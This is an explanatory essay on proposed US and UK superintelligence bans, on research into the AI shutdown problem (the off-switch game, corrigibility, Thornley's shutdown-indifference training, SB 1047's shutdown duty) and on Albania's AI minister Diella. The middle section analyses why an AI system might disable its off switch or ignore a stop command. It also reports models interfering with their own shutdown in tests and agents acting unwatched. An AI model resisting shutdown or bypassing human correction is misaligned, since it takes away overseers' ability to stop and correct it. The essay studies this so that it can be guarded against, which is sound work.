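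The petition also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether a poll or an election would show that the public agrees. It can leave those questions open, but a law has to name someone to decide them. The American bill avoids this problem by making the ban permanent. As Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, "permanent" in practice means until Congress passes another law. Public support would therefore still matter through elections, but Congress could lift the ban without a scientific consensus.

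Sanders first tried to slow AI with a bill, introduced in March 2026, that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can recognise a data centre more easily than a superintelligence, but under the bill developers could keep training models in existing ones.

By September, the sponsors could cite the summer's break-ins and the companies' own promises in support of the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 but has since dropped it. The sponsors complain that none of the companies has done much to keep these promises, and they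 want the law to enforce them.

Britain has a similar campaign. Control AI, the group that Andrea Miotti founded, drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that it is a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law. In February 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked Britain to lead efforts towards an international moratorium. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues that Britain regulated in vitro fertilisation early and helped to negotiate the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and landmines. The fertility rules are a weak precedent, because they worked without any other country's cooperation. Still, Britain has some leverage because Google DeepMind is based there. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,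 said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

### Ban, pause and licence

The American bill combines three instruments, and a legislator could support any one of them without the others.

The ban would shut down one class of AI, superintelligence. It would be illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, so a customer who downloaded one could break the law too. If somebody built one anyway, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise its destruction. That presumably means erasing every copy of the weights, which would be impossible once the company had published them.

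The pause is also a shutdown, but it is temporary and covers far more systems. Landes reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would therefore face extra duties in Europe and a complete stop in the United States. Neither would apply to DeepSeek's V3, which is below the threshold.

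The sponsors tie the end of the pause to the department's rules and give no date, so its length would depend on how fast the government set up the department, hired people who understand frontier models and agreed on a way to review them. If a president who disliked the law tried to obstruct the department in the usual way, by leaving it without staff or rules, the pause would continue.

Once the rules existed, a licensing system would replace the pause. Developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and obtain its final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a much stricter form of restriction than the EU's, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil wanted. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be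 disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Officials could therefore shut down a system already in use, even if it was not a superintelligence.

Under the bill, decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize a company's assets and intellectual property. Companies would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

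Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a milder rival bill, the Frontier Act, in July with four other members of the House. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if that work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Development could otherwise go ahead, whereas the Sanders bill would stop all development above the threshold until the government found a way to let it continue.

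### What would count as superintelligence

The ban's effect depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors have published more than one definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar that was online by 3 September, covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

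The two wordings differ in the level of ability they require and in how many fields it has to cover. They also share a gap, because neither says which humans the machine has to match or exceed. Suppose officials tested a model in 20 cognitive fields, such as programming, translation and diagnosing illness, and got these invented results:

| Compared with | Better | Equal | Worse | "Match or exceed" in a "broad range" | "Exceeds" in "most" |
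|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 14 | 3 | 3 | Banned (17 of 20) | Banned (14 of 20) |
| A typical professional in the field | 7 | 5 | 8 | Probably banned (12 of 20) | Legal (7 of 20) |
| The best person in the field | 2 | 3 | 15 | Unclear (5 of 20) | Legal (2 of 20) |

Whether a model is banned depends as much on the choice of fields as on whom officials compare it with. A list of fields with many kinds of office work would make a ban more likely, while one that included calming a frightened child or running a kitchen would not.

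GPT-6 Astra can program, translate, solve mathematical problems and summarise contracts better than most adults. That range of tasks is broad enough that the summary's wording would probably forbid Astra and quite a few older models. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing otherwise, since its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in general. "Superintelligence" usually means something beyond AGI, but the summary also includes systems that merely match people, so its wording would permanently ban AGI as well.

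The wording in the press release would ban Astra if officials compared it with ordinary adults, but might allow it if they compared it with professionals, which is the comparison OpenAI's lawyers would propose.

The clause about easy modification would further widen the ban described in the summary. If removing safeguards counts as an easy modification, a developer could not make a banned model legal by adding classifiers like Fable 5's. For models with published weights, the clause would also cover whatever a skilled outsider could easily turn them into.

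The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. The Associated Press, which saw the bill first, reports the "exceeds" version in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But all versions also cover AI capable enough to take power from humanity, however it compares with people in other respects. The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" makes sense, because the definition might otherwise have covered a model that wrote convincing propaganda. MIRI's treaty draft has a similar definition but bases its binding rules on training compute. The American bill uses compute only for the pause and bases the ban on capabilities.

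Roll Call also describes a category of systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Taken literally, the deception criterion would cover every frontier model, since any model that can write a villain's dialogue can write a lie. Roll Call calls the provision a ban, whereas Tom's Guide reports only that the bill would restrict certain such systems. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers could fix such a model and keep it. But some dangerous capabilities, such as Mythos's skill at hacking, are hard to remove.

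According to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defined superintelligence more simply in an interview, as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. This is closer to what worries the sponsors, but it covers different systems. A highly intelligent system that could be reliably turned off would be legal, while a fairly unintelligent program might be illegal if it copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it. The definition would also be of little use to inspectors, who would often have to try turning a system off to find out whether they could.

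### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the time of its statement. Sixty-four per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured the current fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent ban, as the Sanders bill proposes, and people who would wait for proof of safety, a position closer to the statement.

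Anger about data centres is easier to document. In an AP-NORC poll cited by the Los Angeles Times, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre for these reasons may have no opinion on superintelligence, and might be content if the company built it in another state.

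### Objections and replies

The vague definition is a legal problem as well as a practical one. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a manager who faces 20 years in prison has good reason to ask which 20 fields the department will test. On the practical side, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when a gradual improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. The sponsors want the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the rules. That could work well for the licence, because the department could publish its tests and revise them. It works less well for the ban, because until the tests existed, developers would have to guess what counted as a serious crime.

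Critics most often object that the work would move abroad, above all to China. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, which predates the bill, relays an argument that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and that the United States can't outlaw a form of knowledge. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping. The bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy and support it with export controls.

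The comparison with Reagan helps the critics more than Sanders. Reagan put new missiles into Europe in 1983, then agreed in 1987 to remove them in return for the Soviet Union removing missiles of its own. The bill would have the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. Some industry figures want an international agreement before any mandatory pause. Casar replied that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address what China would do while the United States paused. A stronger reply is that an American company can lose control of its own system whatever China does, as OpenAI did in July.

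Another objection is that a president could misuse the department, which would write the rules, approve the models, inspect them and enforce the ban. Its head would sit in the president's cabinet, so a president could use it to hold back a company that had annoyed him or to approve a friend's model quickly. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5, which came without a published standard, makes this worry less theoretical. The sponsors answer that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" already hold this power, and that an expert board would advise the department. Voters can at least remove a president, which they can't do with the head of OpenAI. But the board would only advise, and a developer wrongly refused approval would have nowhere else in the country to apply.

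Stopping advanced AI would also deprive people of some benefits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause and a ban in November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins could well stay below the threshold, but a general model that reads the whole medical literature and proposes experiments would probably exceed it. The man may not live long enough to wait for a department to open.

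People who share the sponsors' fears disagree about the bill. Employees of several AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described raising the limit on AI's intelligence step by step as safety techniques improve, which a permanent ban would rule out.

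### After the November elections

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, was still in committee in both chambers after the elections of 3 November. Democrats won control of both chambers, and Ansari made her appeal the next day. The bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, but Sanders intends to reintroduce it in the new one.

The new majority improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Democrats have not united behind a ban. In September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", which falls well short of one. In the Senate, a determined minority can block most bills that lack 60 of the 100 votes. Trump, who has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", could veto the bill, and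 overriding him would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

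## The off-switch game and shutting down a running system

The Sanders bill would let officials order a company to make a dangerous system inoperative, and MIRI's researchers want governments to have an off switch for the whole industry. Both would eventually require someone to turn off a running system. So far this has been easy. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July 2026 if it had known what they were doing. A more capable system might resist being turned off, and researchers have spent more than a decade looking for a design that would not.

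### Why a system might avoid being switched off

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote this remark in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask whether a machine would have reason to let people switch it off.

An AI system might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee doesn't arrive, so a robot that always picks the action most likely to deliver the coffee will disable its switch if it can. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Stephen Omohundro had made the more general argument in 2008 that staying on helps with almost any goal. Designers may therefore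 end up with a system that avoids shutdown although they never asked for one.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks Omohundro's argument proves less than people suppose. A system can have several goals, and if one of them is to respect what people want, it has a reason to stop when they ask. Thorstad considers the worst case, in which people order a shutdown to prevent a catastrophe. To show that a system would resist even then, one must assume that it cares very little about people or that something else matters more to it, and the argument supports neither assumption. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a theorem about most of the goals a system could have reveals little about how a particular system will behave.

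Some formal arguments also assume that training does not constrain how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations, so that it is as likely to resist shutdown there as to accept it. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended this.

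### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design under which a system would serve its own goal best by leaving the switch alone. Their game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. U can be negative, and the robot doesn't know exactly what it is. But the robot's goal is to do what is best for her, so it counts her gains and losses as its own. It can do one of three things:

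- act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0

If the person knows U and chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability. Acting is worth E[U] and stopping is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than either U or 0, waiting is never worse on average than acting or stopping. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

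Suppose an AI system that looks after a company's computers is considering whether to delete a million old files. It puts the chance that nobody needs them at 0.9, in which case deleting them is worth 10. Otherwise it costs 20. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If the system asks the manager first and she knows which files matter, she will stop it in the bad case. Asking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

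But managers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the files matter, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The limit falls quickly as the system becomes surer that nobody needs the files:

| Chance that nobody needs the files | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the manager errs less than |
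|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% of the time |

If the manager mistakenly lets the system delete files she needs, the result is the same as if it had never asked. The system does worse by asking only when she blocks a harmless deletion. A nervous manager who often says no therefore gives it more reason to bypass her than a careless one who always says yes.

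Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more favourable pattern, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but they still don't think a system should always defer. For example, it would be irresponsible to show an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is in no position to correct it.

### What the deference depends on

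In the game, the system leaves its switch alone because its goal is tied to the person's interests and she has information about them that it lacks. The argument fails without that tie, since a system that aimed only to delete as many files as possible would only lose by being stopped. If the system were already certain of her interests, her decision would give it no new information, and any chance that she might be wrong would be a reason to bypass her. A power cut would also switch the system off, but it carries no information about whether the files matter, so the system has no reason to leave itself open to one.

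This is awkward because systems usually become more certain as they gather data. After five years of working for the same manager, a system will probably be more confident about which files she needs than it was in its first week. It will therefore have less reason to ask her, whether or not its confidence is justified.

Designers could keep the system artificially unsure, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants does less for the person, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a system that learns people's preferences from data may disable its off switch if it ignores its own uncertainty and people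 sometimes err.

The game also makes the person the system's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation. A system that could learn from the access logs which files people still use might disable the switch, read the logs and then decide for itself.

### When the system's beliefs are wrong

A system can also be unsure about the wrong things. Suppose a programmer types a plus where she meant a minus, so the system values deleting needed files at +20 instead of -20. It now believes that deleting the files is worth either 10 or 20, depending on whether they are needed. It has no reason to ask, because it thinks a sensible manager would approve in both cases. It will take an order to stop for a mistake.

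*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) warns of errors in how a system values its plans. In CIRL, the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns from a person what she values. In one of the paper's examples, a sign error makes the system assign a value of +54 to a plan that can harm people by 50. The error affects a tenth of systems and the plan is harmful half the time, so the disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases. The average loss is therefore 2.5, which exceeds the largest possible gain of 2. Giving people a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores it.

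Carey objects to an off switch that works only if the designers got the system's values, starting beliefs and way of classifying actions right. People need the switch most when something else has failed, and designers who got all of that right would seldom need it.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that the argument can fail even without a programming error. In one example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. He therefore does better to book without asking if he thinks the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent. An answer could mislead him because he mishears it, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Designers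 could try to make Rob assume that people always answer truthfully, but this would make him bad at any task in which people bluff.

The consequences are worse when the action is irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever. If the system is confident enough that people would accept this, it won't ask them.

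The off-switch game was attractive because a system that was unsure about human values would ask, which seemed to spare designers from having to specify those values correctly. Neth points out that whether the system asks depends on its starting beliefs about those values, and these beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. He also doubts that every system would have reason to learn more. The proof assumes a system that maximises average value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. For safety, designers might prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a system will sometimes avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

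Defenders can answer that a system with good reason to think a person mistaken should not obey her, as with the toddler. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this way of treating a shutdown command is a feature or a bug, in which Carey calls it a bug. But the person at the switch can't easily tell whether the system knows better than she does or has a sign error, because it would be confident in either case. It should be allowed to continue only if it does know better.

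Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a system of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests a shutdown needlessly and that the system knows everything the person has observed. Few managers could guarantee the first, and the second would require the system to monitor people more closely than most would accept.

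### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), before anyone proposed the off-switch game. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it. Besides obeying a stop command, a corrigible system, according to Thorstad's summary, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures if they break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

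An obvious way to get part of this is to compensate the system for being shut down. In the files example, the system expects going ahead to be worth 7, so its designers could program it to value a shutdown at 7 as well. If they set the figure higher, it will try to get itself switched off, and if they set it lower, it will resist shutdown. At exactly 7, it should have no reason to do either.

Carey shows that a system indifferent to its shutdown button will avoid the button if it can gain anything at all by doing so, for instance by using the button's hardware for another purpose, because it loses nothing in exchange. It also has no reason to build a working button into any new system it creates. Designers could try to keep it exactly indifferent at every step, but then its goals would often not determine what it should do. After examining several proposals, Soares and colleagues concluded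 that none met all their requirements and that the problem was still "wide-open".

Later researchers have tried to design systems that don't weigh obedience against the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no system that maximises a single reward can meet all the requirements in every setting, including settings where it could rewrite its own reward. The paper proposes giving the system several goals in a strict order. The system considers the task only after it has satisfied the safety goals, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a command to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on what the system is working on. Both approaches still need a training method that reliably produces a system with the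 intended order of goals.

Carey prefers an approach that relies on fewer assumptions. He proposes a small, separate module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough for people to verify. A lift has an emergency brake for much the same reason, because the brake must work even when the lift's computer fails. Unlike a lift, an AI system might look for ways around the safeguard, so it would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, even if its designers had made mistakes elsewhere. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

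### Training a system not to mind when it stops

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) reduces the task to three requirements. The system should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that these are hard to combine. Under assumptions that look harmless, a system that prefers the outcome of running will try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers the outcome of shutting down will try to get it pressed.

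The proof suggests a solution, which is to build a system with no preference either way. Thornley proposes training systems to compare only outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such a system would rather finish three reports by Friday than two, but it has no preference between running until Friday and running until Monday, however much it could finish over the weekend. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

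Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with agents that collect coins in a simple grid game. The agents could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

He objects that this makes the agents worse at their job. If a short game offers at most one coin and a long game nine, an ordinary agent always prolongs the game and gets nine, while an agent trained by the new method prolongs it half the time and averages five. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness would still give the second agent a perfect score, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness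 in the ordinary sense. The same training could make a delivery robot skip a recharge half the time and leave its parcels undelivered, if its trainers counted a flat battery as the end of a run.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also points to a gap in the protection. When the system plans for a longer run, it assumes it will get one, even if it has only a tiny chance of surviving the shutdown command. It may therefore prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have, and those preparations could be harmful.

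Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely systems are to resist when it matters. Thorstad doubts that Thornley's proof is relevant to that likelihood, because it describes a system that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds in the street than leave it, but he drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares what people want or because it takes the request as a sign of danger.

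This is reasonable to expect of a well-trained model. But, like the off-switch game, it depends on the system's concern for people and willingness to learn from them, and Carey's faulty system shows what happens when an error removes that willingness. Thorstad is probably right that giving up half the coins to guard against a hypothetical fault isn't worthwhile for most products. It seems more worthwhile for a system that could do irreparable damage before anyone found the error.

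### What a law can require

Legislators can't dictate what an AI system prefers, but they can require its owner to have a working off switch. California tried to do this with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill passed both houses at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

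The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would enact a shutdown, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

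Companies that rent out large computing clusters had a similar duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model of this size, the company had to be able to shut down the machines the customer used to train or run its models. This part of the bill is closest to Carey's separate module, because a cloud company can cut the power without the model's cooperation. It could also act if the developer was slow or unwilling.

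A duty of this kind ensures that somebody installs the switch before there is a system that could resist it. It also makes the developer decide in advance what would justify using the switch, which is easier than deciding during an emergency. Such a duty is very useful for a model that runs only on machines the developer owns or rents. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's directive, which showed that a company can withdraw such a model from all its customers.

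Meta, which published the weights of its models, objected that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe. The final text partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. This left out the copies that would be hardest to stop. A cloud company could have shut down some of them, but someone would have had to find a stranger's own computers before shutting down a copy running there.

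Operators also need to know when to use the switch. If SB 1047 had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have had a written list of conditions for a shutdown, presumably including an attack on another company. The agents would still have got into Hugging Face, because nobody was watching them. An inspector who tests the switch under routine conditions also learns little about whether a system would interfere with it when a shutdown would conflict with the system's goals.

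Finally, the people in charge have to be willing to use the off switch. SB 1047 would have required developers to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That was sensible, since switching off a model that helps run a power grid could hurt people. But the more a country relies on a model, the stronger the case for leaving it on, even when it has begun to misbehave. The bill would not have required the grid operator to be able to manage without the model.

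## Albania's AI minister, Diella

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, he said it would "manage and award all public tenders", the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. The German broadcaster DW reported that he promised tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Taken literally, Rama's plan meant that Diella would decide which companies won contracts, without human approval.

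Rama wants Albania to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has long demanded that it deal with corruption first, which gave him a pressing reason to act on tenders. Albania has about 2.3 million people, and Rama calls it "a country of cousins". An official who awards a road contract may well have gone to school with one of the bidders.

Earlier AI avatars in politics, used as candidates or policy advisers, had little success. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes Diella as different because it would probably decide, at least in part, which bids win.

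### The appointment

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence, but it has no staff, building or budget of its own, according to *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in Vanguardia.

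Diella's appointment had little legal basis. DW reports that the cabinet Albania's president approved did not include Diella. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, which assumes that a minister is a physical person who answers to citizens.

On 18 September, the government showed parliament a recorded speech by the avatar, which appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The speech described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025). Opposition members shouted and banged their fists on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

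The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that party leaders asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or enabled fraud, and suggested the programmer. The party also asked the Constitutional Court to decide who is responsible for Diella's decisions.

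Rama also gave a milder account of his plan. El País quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions, and that Diella would only process data and give very fast answers. That would make Diella an adviser, which Albania could have bought without appointing a minister. But an adviser can't make tenders 100 per cent free of corruption, because the person who takes the final decision can still accept a bribe.

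The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice AKSHI used for Diella's avatar, sued the government in April 2026. She says she agreed to play an assistant for public services and learned from the television news that the avatar had become a minister. The government denies misusing her image.

### What the system has done

In practice, Diella helps people use e-Albania. A citizen can ask for a birth certificate, for instance, and the assistant finds the right service and helps prepare the document. The 24 Ore article *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a video the government released in November 2026, in which the avatar claimed over 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal since January 2025. The video also gave a figure of about 20,000 interactions a day for the latest version, Diella 4.0.

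These are the government's own counts, and it hasn't explained what it counts as an interaction. Three million since the launch is about 4,500 a day, so the new version seems to be more than four times as busy as the average. But people talk to Diella 4.0 in ordinary language instead of filling in forms. If every message counts as an interaction, someone who needs eight messages to get one certificate adds eight to the total. The number of documents, about one for every 19 interactions, is more informative.

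Online services can reduce petty corruption even if no AI makes decisions. Albanians used to bribe officials to get documents or appointments quickly, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report. If the portal issues a certificate in a minute, people have no reason to bribe a clerk to speed it up.

The move to online services has also created new middlemen. About 95 per cent of Albania's public services are now available only online, according to an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Older people and others who can't use the portal pay private shops to use it for them. One pensioner paid about $12 for a printed family certificate that the state provides for free.

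Diella had a much smaller role in tenders than its title suggested. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what that role was. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told them the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella to EFE as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

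### The model of November 2026

The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri* describes a new procurement system that Rama presented in November. A central purchasing body will buy on behalf of the ministries, with AI helping at every stage. Each company will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so companies will no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. AI will analyse risks and draft the tender documents, and people will make the decisions. Rama said work on building the system was about to start.

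A second AI system, Gjoni, is to join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes. Rama also promised that anyone with doubts would be able to check a tender by hand. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, he said that, contrary to early claims about the idea, the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen".

| | September 2025 announcement | November 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
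| Who awards the contract | Diella | Officials |
| What the AI does | Manages and awards all tenders | Analyses risk, prepares documents and supports each stage |
| How outsiders can check it | No details of human oversight | Anyone with concerns can follow the process and check it by hand |
| Status | Announced as a cabinet post | Construction about to begin |

The government has therefore returned Diella to a role close to that of an adviser, instead of delegating decisions to it. That is probably wise, but how much officials decide will depend on what happens before a decision reaches them. Rama said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. People usually rig tenders at these stages. If the specifications for a hospital scanner describe a feature that only one manufacturer offers, the official who makes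 the final decision will have only one bid to consider.

Checking by hand is a safeguard if a losing company can see the data and settings behind its score as well as the score itself. Rama seems to expect people to check less over time. He said losers will want to check every page at first, but he hopes they will then start to believe that the winners deserved to win. If he is right, few people will be checking when the system makes its first serious mistake or when somebody first tampers with it.

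Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement is better than its reputation. Direct negotiations without a competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012, the year before he took office, to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. If these numbers are right, ordinary legal reform achieved a good deal before Diella awarded any contracts. But they measure only whether a competition took place, not whether it was rigged.

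### The investigation into AKSHI

The most serious allegations about rigged tenders concern AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. In December 2025, SPAK, Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime, had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, placed under house arrest. According to the Tirana Times, SPAK suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders.

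OCCRP examined the case in August 2026, and IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises its findings. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of steering contracts to the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. At that time, none of the accused had been indicted or convicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and EFE reported a month later that there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

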